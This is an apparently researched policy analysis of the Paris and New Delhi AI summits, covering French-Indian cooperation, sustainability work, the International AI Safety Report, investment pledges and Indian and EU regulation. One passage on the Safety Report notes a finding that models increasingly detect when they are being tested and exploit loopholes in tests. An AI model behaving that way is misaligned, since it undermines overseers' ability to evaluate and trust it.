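The coalition's most useful work may be on measurement. Companies measure AI's energy use, water use and emissions in different ways, which makes it hard for buyers to choose the more efficient product. ITU (2026) warned, in a paper updated for the New Delhi summit, that conflicting methods would undermine efforts to make AI more sustainable. The coalition has been working on a common approach with three standards bodies, ITU, ISO and IEEE, and planned to publish a guide for public purchasers in the second half of 2026. It has also set up a group on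 protecting oceans and coasts, and an online directory that includes 25 projects on making AI greener and 41 on using AI for the environment.

India's summit gave the coalition more practical work. The working group on resilience, which France co-chaired, created the Resilient AI Challenge, a competition to shrink AI models so that they use less energy while staying accurate. Entrants could work on models that take in text, audio or images, and the organisers planned to announce the winners in Geneva in July 2026. The working group also drew up voluntary principles that encourage governments to favour energy-efficient hardware and models in their purchasing.

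All of this fits Bili's description of Paris as a start that others would build on. But the coalition cannot make a company publish or cut its energy use. When it reviewed its first year, it gave the number of members, conferences and listed projects, but no figure for energy saved.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bili's weakest claim is that the Safety Report was an achievement of the Paris summit. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 30 nations agreed to develop a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. The UK government, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, to lead the work. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, and Paris was the next summit at which to present it.

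Britain also kept the project going. DSIT (2025), the British technology department, promised to provide the secretariat until governments agreed on a permanent international home. A year later the secretariat was still in Britain's AI Security Institute (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Staff from Mila, the Quebec research institute with which Bengio is affiliated, share the work.

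The delegates in Paris probably made little use of the report. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, told students in lecture slides shortly after the summit that the report was meant to inform the discussion in Paris and that this "didn't happen" (Knott, 2025, *A summary of what’s in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*). In a single answer, Bili took credit for moving the conversation away from safety and for the main scientific report on safety.

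The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 3 February 2026, four days after he spoke. It made two main changes. It added scenarios and forecasts, drawing on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, to give policymakers a better idea of what might happen by 2030. It also narrowed its subject to "emerging risks", those from the most capable systems, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The environment was one of the subjects Bili most wanted governments to discuss, so the new edition moved further from the Paris agenda.

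Bengio and colleagues found that safety testing had become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. They also found that AI's spread was very uneven, which supports India's case for diffusion. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably less than 10% does.

Another of their findings illustrates Bili's point about speed. They judged that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026, the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but anyone relying on the half-hour figure from February would badly underestimate current systems. The team had already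 begun to publish shorter updates between editions, and issued the second for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) in November 2025.

More than 30 countries and international organisations, including France, India and China, nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition. The United States did not nominate anyone, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back this edition after backing the first. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, each wrote a foreword. Narayan said that the New Delhi summit would showcase the report.

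A UN panel now covers the topics that the Safety Report dropped. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, which published its preliminary findings on 1 July 2026. The findings cover human rights, the economy, the environment and child safety as well as the science of AI, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

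The American and British governments turned down the Paris declaration for nearly opposite reasons. Washington thought it went too far and objected to its multilateral, inclusive and environmental language. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions about national security.

Britain's refusal was therefore narrower than it looked, since it continued to run the Safety Report and supported the Coalition for Sustainable AI. The coalition's *Members & Supporters* lists 14 government supporters, including Britain, India, Kenya and Chile, but not the United States. Google, Salesforce and several American foundations nevertheless helped to fund Current AI, one of the Paris projects.

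Critics who called the pledge empty had a good case, because the declaration was voluntary and a government could sign it without changing a law or spending anything. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency about security risks and economic disruption. ITU was more favorable, describing the declaration on its AI for Good site as a foundation for policies that put inclusion, sustainability and cooperation first. But ITU was not a neutral judge, since the declaration had named its AI for Good conference as one of the next milestones and ITU was helping to launch the sustainability coalition.

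The dispute hurt the projects less than it hurt the declaration. None of the projects needed every government at the summit to sign, and France could bring them to the next summit regardless of what Washington thought of the declaration.

### What France gained by backing India

A summit host normally loses control of the agenda when the next host takes over, but by working closely with India, France got a second summit at which to promote what it had begun in Paris. "We want to go further on implementation," Bili said at CSIS, according to The Morung Express. Kwatra likewise said the word "impact" in the title of India's summit stood for a move from discussion to results.

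India was also an attractive partner because it belongs to neither side of the contest between the United States and China. Both France and India want their own AI industries, but neither can build everything it needs. At the New Delhi session on languages, Abhishek Singh said a fully independent country would have to control its energy, data centres, chips, models and applications. No country controls them all, he said, so sovereignty in practice means being able to choose between suppliers. By that standard, cooperation can make both countries more independent because it gives each another supplier. Suno Sutra still relies on American technology. Its language models are Indian and part of its funding is French, but the prototype runs on an Nvidia processor. Its developers say other processors would also work.

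India and the European Union had just announced a free trade agreement after about 18 years of talks, and Allen asked both ambassadors what it would mean for AI. Bili welcomed it as a two-way bridge for technology and science as well as goods. Kwatra expected it to include technology but said he had not seen the details. Allen told the audience that one of the ambassadors had quietly thanked him for the agreement, joking that American trade policy had helped push India and Europe together.

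The French and Indian governments had also declared 2026 the India-France Year of Innovation, a programme of joint events in science and technology. When Kwatra mentioned it at CSIS, he credited the description to Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI. Modi and Macron opened the year together in Mumbai on 17 February, two days before the leaders' session of the AI summit. France could therefore present its role in the summit as part of a wider partnership.

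Officials had prepared the cooperation on AI in a series of policy roundtables. The first, a closed meeting at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru on 25 January 2025, dealt with the positions the two countries might take at the Paris summit two weeks later. The second was an official side event in Paris. Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, chaired it with Amit Shukla, who headed the cyber diplomacy division of India's foreign ministry, and Ajay Sood gave the opening remarks. *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India, calls it a "track 1.5" dialogue, the diplomatic term for talks that mix officials with outside experts. Allen referred to another roundtable in November 2025, when preparations for New Delhi were under way. These meetings gave the two governments a regular channel between summits,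 which the summit series itself lacks.

### Macron in New Delhi

Bili promised that Macron would bring a big delegation to New Delhi, with several ministers, researchers and business people, and that France and India would hold many side events on sustainable and public-interest AI. Macron came and spoke at the leaders' session on 19 February.

Macron gave much of his attention to protecting children from AI-generated and other online abuse. He wanted governments and platforms to act on this, and made it a priority of France's G7 presidency in 2026. France was then preparing to bar children under 15 from social media. Macron's emphasis differed from Bili's complaint about a defensive approach to safety. The French government was still interested in the harm that AI can do, but it preferred to talk about harm that voters already recognise.

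Macron also warned countries against depending on foreign companies for digital technology and becoming little more than a market for them. Paul Kagame had said much the same about Africa in Kigali the year before. The argument suited an Indian audience and was also the rationale for Current AI.

The promised work on public-interest AI and sustainable AI went ahead. The main French-Indian showpiece on public-interest AI was a session on 20 February where Current AI and Bhashini demonstrated the Suno Sutra device. Bouverot argued there that AI has to represent regional communities and their cultures as well as nations. At the end, the hosts announced a competition for developers to build on the device, and Bhashini committed $110,000 to it. This appears to be the contest that the partners later opened to start-ups, students and researchers under the name Vyoma, as reported in *Digital India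 Bhashini Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch VYOMA*. On sustainable AI, France and its partners brought the voluntary principles, the model-shrinking competition and the updated paper on common standards.

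## Do AI summits bring investment, as the ambassadors argued?

Very large investment pledges accompanied both summits, but there is little evidence that the summits caused them. In France, most of the developers had found or were finalising a site within a year of the Paris summit, but the two biggest projects were still years from completion. In India, the three American pledges discussed at CSIS were public two to four months before the New Delhi summit began. A summit probably influences when companies announce an investment more than whether they make it. It can also help by committing a head of government to removing obstacles.

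### The €109 billion promised in Paris

In CSIS's recording, Bili called the Paris summit a very powerful catalyst and cited about €109 billion in promised private investment. Allen called this a high return on the cost of a summit, and Bili agreed.

The €109 billion figure comes from Macron's speech closing the summit's first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). He said investors were confirming the money "for the years to come". Most of it was for data centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025), and a few foreign investors accounted for much of the total. The United Arab Emirates promised between €30 billion and €50 billion. The Tunisian business magazine Managers gives the higher figure and names the investor as MGX, an Emirati fund that planned a one-gigawatt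 AI campus. It also lists €20 billion from the Canadian asset manager Brookfield, including €15 billion for data centres, and €6 billion from Amazon for cloud infrastructure. MGX and Brookfield made up between 46% and 64% of the total, depending on how much MGX spends.

On 30 January 2026, the day Bili spoke at CSIS, the French government reported that officials had identified 63 suitable sites for data centres and that developers had secured 26 of them (Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, *Rencontres des Centres de données*, 2026). Thirteen developers had announced projects at the AI summit or at the government's investment summits, and more than three-quarters of them had a site or were about to get one.

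Electricity was further behind. Developers wanted 28.6 gigawatts, but only 5.8 gigawatts, about a fifth, had both a site and a commitment to connect it to the grid. Even that would be nearly four times the data-centre capacity France had at the end of 2025, which was about 1.5 gigawatts according to a Schneider Electric estimate in the Financial Times' *France’s €110bn AI boom tests Emmanuel Macron’s tech ambitions*.

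*Follow the money* (Lahaye, 2026), an investigation for the French corporate watchdog Observatoire des multinationales, cites a more flattering figure. The newspaper La Tribune estimated that the government had "secured" nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion after ten months. "Secured" may not mean that investors had raised the money, since the ministry uses the word for projects that have found a site. People in the industry told the Financial Times that companies often announce large data centres years before their financing is complete.

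Neither of the two largest investors was close to finishing its project. MGX plans to build its campus in Fouju, a village of 650 people outside Paris, with the French AI company Mistral, the chipmaker Nvidia and France's public investment bank as partners. The campus was still at the planning stage in June 2026, according to *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report in Terra Daily. The regional environmental authority had called its scale "extraordinary", and some residents were worried. Brookfield won a former steelworks in northern France, but does not expect its first electricity there until 2029.

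Smaller projects can move faster. The American data-centre operator Digital Realty told a parliamentary inquiry that it had kept the promises it made to Macron in May 2025, often ahead of schedule, according to the Assemblée nationale's hearing record. But it made those promises at Choose France, the government's annual investment summit, not at the AI summit.

### Would the money have come anyway?

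Choose France is a useful comparison because it is purely a business event, with no declaration to negotiate and no working groups. It raised €40.8 billion in pledges in 2025 and €93 billion in June 2026, according to The Paypers' *France secures EUR 93 bln in investment*. Most of the second figure came from SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, which promised up to €75 billion for data centres. Nachez (2026) notes in *Choose France 2026* that only €45 billion of the €93 billion was a firm commitment. Still, France could attract promises on the scale of the Paris summit without hosting another AI summit. Bili could reply that the Paris summit had first drawn investors' attention to France, and the sequence of events does not rule that out.

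Some of the totals also include old projects. In November 2026 the government held a second event under the Choose France name, aimed at investment by companies already in the country. It announced €42.5 billion across all sectors, but only €14.9 billion was for new projects, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026). Adding up the totals from successive summits would therefore overstate the investment. The largest data-centre project was a planned €3 billion joint venture between the telecoms company Orange and the asset manager Morrison, with a target of 400 megawatts.

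Macron himself attributed the 2025 investment mostly to France's electricity supply, telling investors that they only had to "plug, baby, plug". He said that more than 75% of French power is nuclear and that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours the previous year, so it could supply many data centres without burning more fossil fuel.

Data centres have also paid a reduced electricity tax since 2018, and the 2026 budget lowered it further. A former member of an environmental commission that reviewed applications told Lahaye that the tax cut had greatly increased the number and size of projects. Most applications were for around 80 megawatts in 2020 and closer to 250 by 2025. France therefore already had a data-centre boom when the summit took place.

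The best argument for the summit is that it involved the president in solving investors' problems. Macron promised them the approach used to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral after the 2019 fire, with a fixed deadline, simpler procedures and one person in charge. Officials then gave the largest investors a single contact to guide them through the bureaucracy, and investors told the Financial Times that this had helped. Projects without such support can be slow. Telehouse, a Japanese operator, announced a €1 billion expansion in 2024 that was running about two years late because of administrative delays. The arrangement may not last, since Macron cannot run again in 2027.

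Bili also mentioned a recent chart showing France with a large share of foreign AI investment projects. He may have meant figures from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. EGE's *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), a report by students at a French business-intelligence school, cites UNCTAD's count of $69 billion in announced French data-centre investment over nine months. That would support his claim that France had become unusually attractive, but it too counts announced investments.

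### The Commission's €200 billion

Bili credited the summit with drawing the European Commission's attention to AI, and noted that the Commission announced €200 billion of investment across Europe at about the same time. Only €50 billion of this was public money, according to the newsletter French Tech Updates. Private investors were to provide the rest, and the American firms KKR and Blackstone were among those that said they would take part. The Commission set aside €20 billion for four "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI.

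The Paris summit was a good place for the European Commission to make the announcement, but parts of the programme predated it. The EU had already chosen seven sites for smaller computing centres, known as AI factories, in December 2024. In a review of the first year of its AI action plan, the Commission counted 19 AI factories and 76 expressions of interest in building gigafactories, from 16 member states. The expressions of interest are evidence of demand for subsidies more than of progress, because they do not commit anyone to build.

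By November 2026 Macron was asking for more money. Njeh (2026), in *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*, reports that he wanted Europe to have one gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028, with some reserved for European companies such as Mistral. This would take about €50 billion over five years. He would have had less reason to ask if the money announced in February 2025 had been on course to give European companies the computing power they needed.

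### How many AI start-ups does France have?

Bili told the CSIS audience that France had more than 2,000 AI start-ups, about twice the French government's own count. *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a document promoting France as an AI power, counts more than 1,000 in 2025 and names Mistral, H and Poolside among the best known. Both numbers may be defensible, since almost any software company can now call itself an AI company. But a government trying to impress investors had good reason to use the larger number if it trusted it.

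A count of start-ups also leaves out who finances them. Antoine Valentin, a right-wing member of parliament, pointed out in a written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), that Mistral's main investors are not European. He also cited Stanford's estimate that private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than twice what France was promised over several years.

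### The Indian pledges

Allen saw a similarity between the French experience and that of India, where Microsoft, Google and Amazon had each announced investments of more than $10 billion. Kwatra said the real sums were significantly larger. The table also includes the two biggest pledges Indian companies made during the summit.

| Date | Company | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | Google | $15 billion over five years | An AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, with a gigawatt-scale data centre |
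| 9 December 2025 | Microsoft | $17.5 billion over four years | Cloud and AI infrastructure, and training |
| 10 December 2025 | Amazon | More than $35 billion by 2030 | All its Indian businesses, including AI, logistics and exports |
| 17 February 2026 | Adani | $100 billion by 2035 | AI data centres running on renewable energy |
| 19 February 2026 | Reliance | $110 billion over seven years | Data centres and other AI infrastructure |

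The three American pledges add up to at least $67.5 billion, so Kwatra was right about the size. But Allen was wrong to describe them all as investments in AI projects, because Amazon's figure covers everything the company does in India, including its online shop.

The American companies made their pledges before the summit, so it can have caused them only if the companies were anticipating it. They knew from February 2025 that India would host, and may have wanted to please the government or to have good news in time. But Microsoft and Amazon were already investing heavily in India before then. In May 2023, Amazon's cloud business promised $12.7 billion by 2030, and in January 2025 Microsoft promised $3 billion. Both had a strong commercial reason to invest, since India is a huge market with a large software industry that buys cloud services.

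The summit's influence is easier to see in the two Indian pledges, because the companies announced them during the summit week. But it may have affected the timing of the announcements more than the decisions to invest. The amounts may also overlap with the American ones, because Adani's data-centre joint venture is one of Google's partners in Visakhapatnam. The plans run for seven years or more, so even companies that keep their promises would have spent only a small part of the money by December 2026.

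Tax policy is another possible cause, but it came too late to explain the American announcements. On 1 February 2026, two days after the CSIS panel, India's finance minister proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that use Indian data centres to sell cloud services worldwide. Without it, a foreign company might have worried that running its services from India would make more of its global profits taxable there. The measure fitted Modi's invitation at the summit, quoted in PIB's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026): "Design and develop in India. Deliver to the world." The tax holiday may encourage companies to build more than the Indian market needs, and may also have made Adani's and Reliance's plans more attractive, since both will need foreign tenants.

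### Why build in India at all?

Allen asked Kwatra why companies needed data centres in India when they could serve Indian customers over the internet from the United States, France or the Emirates. Kwatra said he was not the best person to explain the technical side. He accepted that companies could deliver part of the service remotely, but argued that some of it worked better from within India.

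One reason is delay. Light in a fibre-optic cable takes at least an eighth of a second to travel from Mumbai to the American east coast and back, and real connections are slower. The delay hardly matters when someone asks for a long written report, but it is noticeable in a spoken conversation, and India hopes to use voice to reach people who don't read or type easily. Delay doesn't matter for training a model, which a company can do wherever electricity and chips are available.

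Another reason is the law. India's central bank has required payment companies to store their Indian payment data in the country since 2018, and many banks and public bodies prefer to keep other sensitive data there too. Cost is a weaker reason. Land, construction and staff are cheaper in India than in the United States, but India has to import the chips, the most expensive part of an AI data centre, at world prices.

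Allen's own explanation was "speed to power", or how long a data centre must wait for electricity. Sia Partners' *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique* (2026) puts the wait for a grid connection at up to seven years, while the building takes about two. Expensive chips soon become outdated, so a company may prefer a country where electricity costs more but is available sooner. Allen said India had shown it could add generating capacity faster than many other countries. Kwatra agreed and credited Modi's government, but said energy was only part of India's appeal.

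Official figures support the claim about construction. India's power ministry reported about 249 gigawatts of generating capacity in March 2014 and just over 500 gigawatts, roughly double, in October 2025. But much of the recent growth came from solar panels, which produce nothing at night, while data centres run around the clock. Coal still generates roughly 70% of India's electricity, so a data centre on the Indian grid causes far more emissions than one in France unless its owner pays for clean power and storage.

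New power stations don't guarantee a quick connection either. France has more electricity than it needs, but the head of Telehouse in France told the Financial Times that getting a connection there could take eight years. India's grid also has problems. In 2025 solar plants in Rajasthan had to cut their output at midday because there were too few lines to carry the electricity away. Jibu Elias's warning at the Stimson Center about power, land and permits is also hard to reconcile with Allen's optimism. India may still be faster than its competitors, but its record in building power stations doesn't prove it.

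Water is also a constraint, because many data centres evaporate it to cool their equipment. Chennai, one of India's main data-centre cities, nearly ran out of water in 2019 when its reservoirs dried up. Companies can install cooling systems that need little water, but these usually use more electricity.

### What the money buys

Allen also asked what the investments would mean for India's capabilities and prosperity. Kwatra answered by dividing AI into five layers: energy at the bottom, then infrastructure, compute, model development, and deployment and adoption at the top. He said each foreign investment would fit into one of these layers and have an Indian partner. Most of the money was going into infrastructure and compute, he said, but he also saw room for partnerships on models. He expected the greatest burst of activity in the top layer, where Indians would develop applications that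 could spread to other countries.

This is a plausible strategy, but investment in the lower layers does not guarantee success in the higher ones. Data centres create few jobs for their cost. Digital Realty told the French inquiry that it had invested €2.5 billion in France since 1999 and employed 400 people there, with just over 1,500 more working for its subcontractors. That is about €1.3 million per job. Most of the benefit to India would have to come from how people use the computing power.

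France has had trouble with that step. Valentin's question cites a November 2025 report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, which found that the government had done little or nothing about several priorities in its AI strategy, including training and helping businesses to adopt AI. The strategy also had no national coordinator from July 2025 until March 2026. France was raising record sums for data centres while neglecting the top layer. Kwatra could fairly say that India is better placed there because of its experience with Aadhaar and UPI.

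Ownership is the other difficulty. *Dépendances numériques* (Theatrum Belli, 2026) reports that the French inquiry found data centres had reserved nearly 15 gigawatts of electrical capacity, equal to 24% of the country's nuclear capacity, and that the projects would mostly benefit American cloud companies. According to the inquiry, more than 90% of the power reserved for planned data centres was for companies from outside Europe (Kloetzli, *Data centers en France*, 2026). The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, is a Green member of parliament who wants a moratorium on data centres that do not serve French sovereignty. In *Une enquête sur nos vulnérabilités*, she argues that who uses a data centre's storage and computing power matters more than where it stands.

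Events during the inquiry strengthened her case. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, and access did not return until July. Even a country that hosted many data centres could have lost access. India faces the same risk with models, the layer where Kwatra hoped for partnerships, and this is one reason it also pays for its own.

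### The trade agreement with the European Union

India and the EU had concluded negotiations on their free trade agreement on 27 January, three days before the panel. Kwatra expected it to help the AI industry mainly through services and investment. He said it would cover all four "modes" of trade in services recognised by the World Trade Organization:

1. A company sells a service across a border, as when a French firm rents computing time in India.
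2. A customer travels abroad to use a service.
3. A company sets up a business in the other country, such as a data centre.
4. Professionals go to the other country to work.

He also expected trade in "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines controlled by AI, and in their components. But he presented these expectations as assumptions, and Bili's image of a two-way bridge was even vaguer.

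Neither ambassador could point to any AI investment that depended on the agreement, and it was too soon for there to be any. After negotiators finish, lawyers still have to review the text, both sides have to sign it, and the European Parliament has to approve it. Cooperation on skilled workers is more directly connected to AI. In its one-year review, the European Commission listed among its AI plan's achievements an EU-India office that helps skilled people move to Europe legally. The office could give Indian engineers new opportunities, but India could also lose some of the people it needs to build the upper layers at home.

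## What did the ambassadors say about safety and regulation?

At CSIS, Kwatra said that safety was still central to AI policy but now meant more than it had at Bletchley Park, and that governments should keep AI safe without stifling innovation. Bili was more concerned that countries would end up with conflicting rules. Kwatra's answer matched Indian policy in January 2026, when the government saw no need for a general AI law, though by October its IT minister wanted one.

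### Kwatra on impact and regulation

Kwatra brought up regulation before anyone asked. Explaining the word "impact" in the summit's title, he said in CSIS's recording that societies deploying a technology should move towards outcomes and implementation, and not confine themselves to regulation. The news agency IANS describes this as a shift away from "abstract regulation", which makes him sound more hostile to regulation than he was. He treated rules as insufficient but did not call for governments to do without them.

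Towards the end, Allen reminded Kwatra that the summit series had begun with safety. He asked how India approached regulation and whether governance would appear in the summit declaration. Kwatra replied that the definition of safety had expanded since the first summit, but did not say what it now included. He also corrected Allen's "regulation" to "governance".

Kwatra also said that governments have to make sure an AI product is safe and, as a separate task, that it is used safely. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent is an unsafe product, for example, while an image generator can work as intended and still do harm when someone uses it to fake a photograph of a politician taking a bribe. He wanted protection against both risks, without rules that would discourage companies, investors and young engineers.

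The distinction matters for India because it has far more control over use than over products. It can punish the person who spreads the fake photograph, but American companies make most of the advanced models that Indians use, and India has little say in how those companies test them. Kwatra didn't discuss this problem or answer the question about the declaration.

### India's guidelines and the laws behind them

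Kwatra's answer closely followed the India AI Governance Guidelines. The IT ministry published them on 5 November 2025 as a step towards the summit, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). The drafting committee had instructions to draw on existing laws. The guidelines contain seven principles, a set of recommendations, an action plan, and practical advice for companies and regulators. The principles are also called sutras, but they are different from the summit's three sutras. One of them, "Innovation over Restraint", means that responsible innovation should normally take priority over caution.

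The guidelines are voluntary. When they came out, Krishnan said, "Our focus remains on using existing legislation wherever possible," as quoted in Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI mission*. On 19 December 2025 the government told the upper house of parliament that a single AI law was not necessary at that stage. It acknowledged that AI could cause discrimination and exclusion, but expected existing laws and sector regulators to deal with this, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

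India Briefing's *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses* (2026) names the two main laws. The Information Technology Act of 2000 covers online offences such as impersonation and sets out what platforms must do about illegal content. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 governs how organisations collect and use personal data. Neither requires a developer to test a model before releasing it. The data law also exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, which is useful for training AI models. When the government published the detailed rules in November 2025, it gave companies 18 months to comply with most of them, so much of this protection was not yet in force when Kwatra spoke.

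India also has an AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025. It is a network of universities and research centres that works on problems such as bias and detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI). It can advise the government, but it cannot make a company submit a model for testing or delay a release. Tech Policy Press' *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* argues that the guidelines lack detail and would have been more useful alongside a broader set of measures. The criticism is fair, because the framework leaves so much to older laws.

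On 10 February 2026, 11 days after the CSIS panel, the ministry amended its binding rules for online platforms, effective 20 February, as Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026) reports. Platforms must now permanently label AI-generated content and remove illegal content within three hours of an order from the authorities, down from 36. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) adds that platforms have wider duties to detect and block unlawful material themselves.

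Amlan Mohanty, an Indian technology lawyer, defended this combination in Asianet Newsable's *India's AI strategy*. He called the general framework light-touch and flexible, with targeted rules for specific risks such as deepfakes, and thought other developing countries could follow it. The labels fit that description well, but the three-hour limit does not because, according to DW, it applies to content that is illegal under any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order. The limit is only partly a rule about AI, and it restricts speech heavily because a platform can hardly check within three hours whether an order is justified, so it has a strong incentive to delete the content before checking.

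### How India came round to a law

The government's opposition to a general AI law weakened within months of the summit. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that in April a new official body, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including chatbot developers. By July Krishnan was saying that existing laws had been enough to deal with the first problems but that India might need dedicated legislation, according to *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026).

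Krishnan cited the United States as one sign that opinion had changed. In Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), he said it had been "the loudest voice against AI regulation" but was now restricting access to some of the most advanced AI models. He wanted mandatory guardrails for AI platforms that would not stifle innovation. Kwatra had used much the same language in January to explain India's policy, which did not include a general AI law.

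On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. He called safety its most important point, as quoted in Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). According to Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026), he did not think legislation would be enough and wanted industry to play a large part in carrying out the rules. On 23 October he said AI's risks now justified a law.

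The paper was still not out on 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason for the delay (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). Bili's warning that governments risk falling behind the technology applied even to a paper that was only meant to start a discussion. Meanwhile, the telecoms regulator had acted within the older approach, publishing draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunications on 30 October (Rai, *TRAI & AI*, 2026).

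It is still unclear what the law would require. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues that its content matters more than whether it passes, and that it should hold the state to the same standard as business. He would also borrow the European Union's method of setting stricter rules for riskier uses. His point about the state is a good one, because the February rules gave companies more duties and officials more practical power.

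### Bili and fragmented rules

Bili's worry about conflicting rules was part of his advice for New Delhi. IANS attributes it to both ambassadors and adds that they wanted to respect national approaches, but in CSIS's recording only Bili raises this worry. Kwatra talked about the balance India had struck for itself. If every country struck its own balance, the result could be the variety of rules that Bili wanted to avoid.

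The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state, so France cannot simply write its own AI rules. The act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, including systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies that make these systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work and allow people to oversee them. For many other uses, the main duty is transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on, have separate obligations.

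The act largely prevents fragmentation among the EU's 27 countries, but it widens the gap between Europe and countries with lighter rules. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the act, France joined Germany and Italy in proposing codes of conduct instead of binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, partly out of concern for European companies such as Mistral.

When Bili spoke, the EU was already considering a delay to the high-risk rules. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU agreed to one in the summer of 2026. It postponed the high-risk obligations, originally due that August, by 16 months, while transparency rules took effect on 2 August as planned. India and Europe were therefore moving closer together, as India prepared a law and Europe postponed parts of its own. But a company selling in both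 places will benefit only if the two require similar tests and documents, which a delay in Europe doesn't ensure.

France made some progress on a narrower subject at the G7 summit it hosted in Évian in June. The leaders called for shared rules to protect children online in place of separate national ones. France included India in the discussions as a partner country, though the common framework was meant for advanced economies. Child protection is probably the easiest area of AI policy to agree on, since no government wants to oppose it.

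### Sood and the "role model" remark

Ajay Sood gave the conference a fuller account of Indian policy than Kwatra had. He stressed safety, accountability, transparency and inclusion, and called the approach "techno-legal", according to IANS's *India is pursuing trust-based AI governance vision*. A techno-legal approach builds legal requirements into the technology. One example is a permanent label inside an image file, which software can check for without waiting for a court. The approach works when engineers can turn a rule into a simple test, so it is much less useful for questions such as whether a model will deceive its users, which nobody can reliably test.

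Sood also said equitable access was part of the purpose. He did not want computing power, data and models to remain concentrated in a few countries or companies, and he hoped for progress in New Delhi on global governance as well as safety. That last aim was awkward because a Trump administration official was on the next panel.

The panel included Russ Headlee, a State Department official, and Dean Ball, a former official who had helped to write the administration's AI Action Plan. The panel also included Shana Mansbach of Fathom, an organisation that argues for independent bodies to check whether AI systems are safe.

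The same day, a senior State Department official said the United States broadly supported India's light-touch approach and hoped the summit would inspire other countries to follow it. Whitford (2026) reported this in *India poised to be AI policy 'role model' at summit* for MLex, a regulatory news service. The official was almost certainly Headlee, because he was the only State Department speaker on CSIS's agenda and the report appeared about three hours after his panel was due to end.

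Indian officials had been making the same pitch since at least March 2025, when Abhishek Singh said India did not need rules as strict as the EU's and predicted that its approach would set a global example, according to Manifest's *For AI in India, we don’t feel the need for stringent regulations*. American support for that idea was partly commercial, since India is a huge market for American AI companies and light rules make it easier to serve. But the praise came before the February rules, which give platforms three hours to remove content, and American companies own many of those platforms.

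### What Washington rejected and what it accepted

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, led the American delegation to New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said there (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He approved of the summits' shift from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but suspected it was mostly cosmetic. He said that the UN's new dialogue on AI maintained an atmosphere of fear, and that an obsession with risks such as climate and equity gave officials an excuse to centralise power.

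Kratsios said that governments need policies to protect the public if people are to trust AI, and named children, workers and intellectual property among the subjects for American legislation. He preferred rules for particular industries and uses to a general AI law, as India did at the time. He announced an industry-led initiative on open and secure standards for AI agents. In his view, each country should govern AI for itself and buy the best technology available, which he said was American. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the US rejection of global governance and the export offer as parts of the same message.

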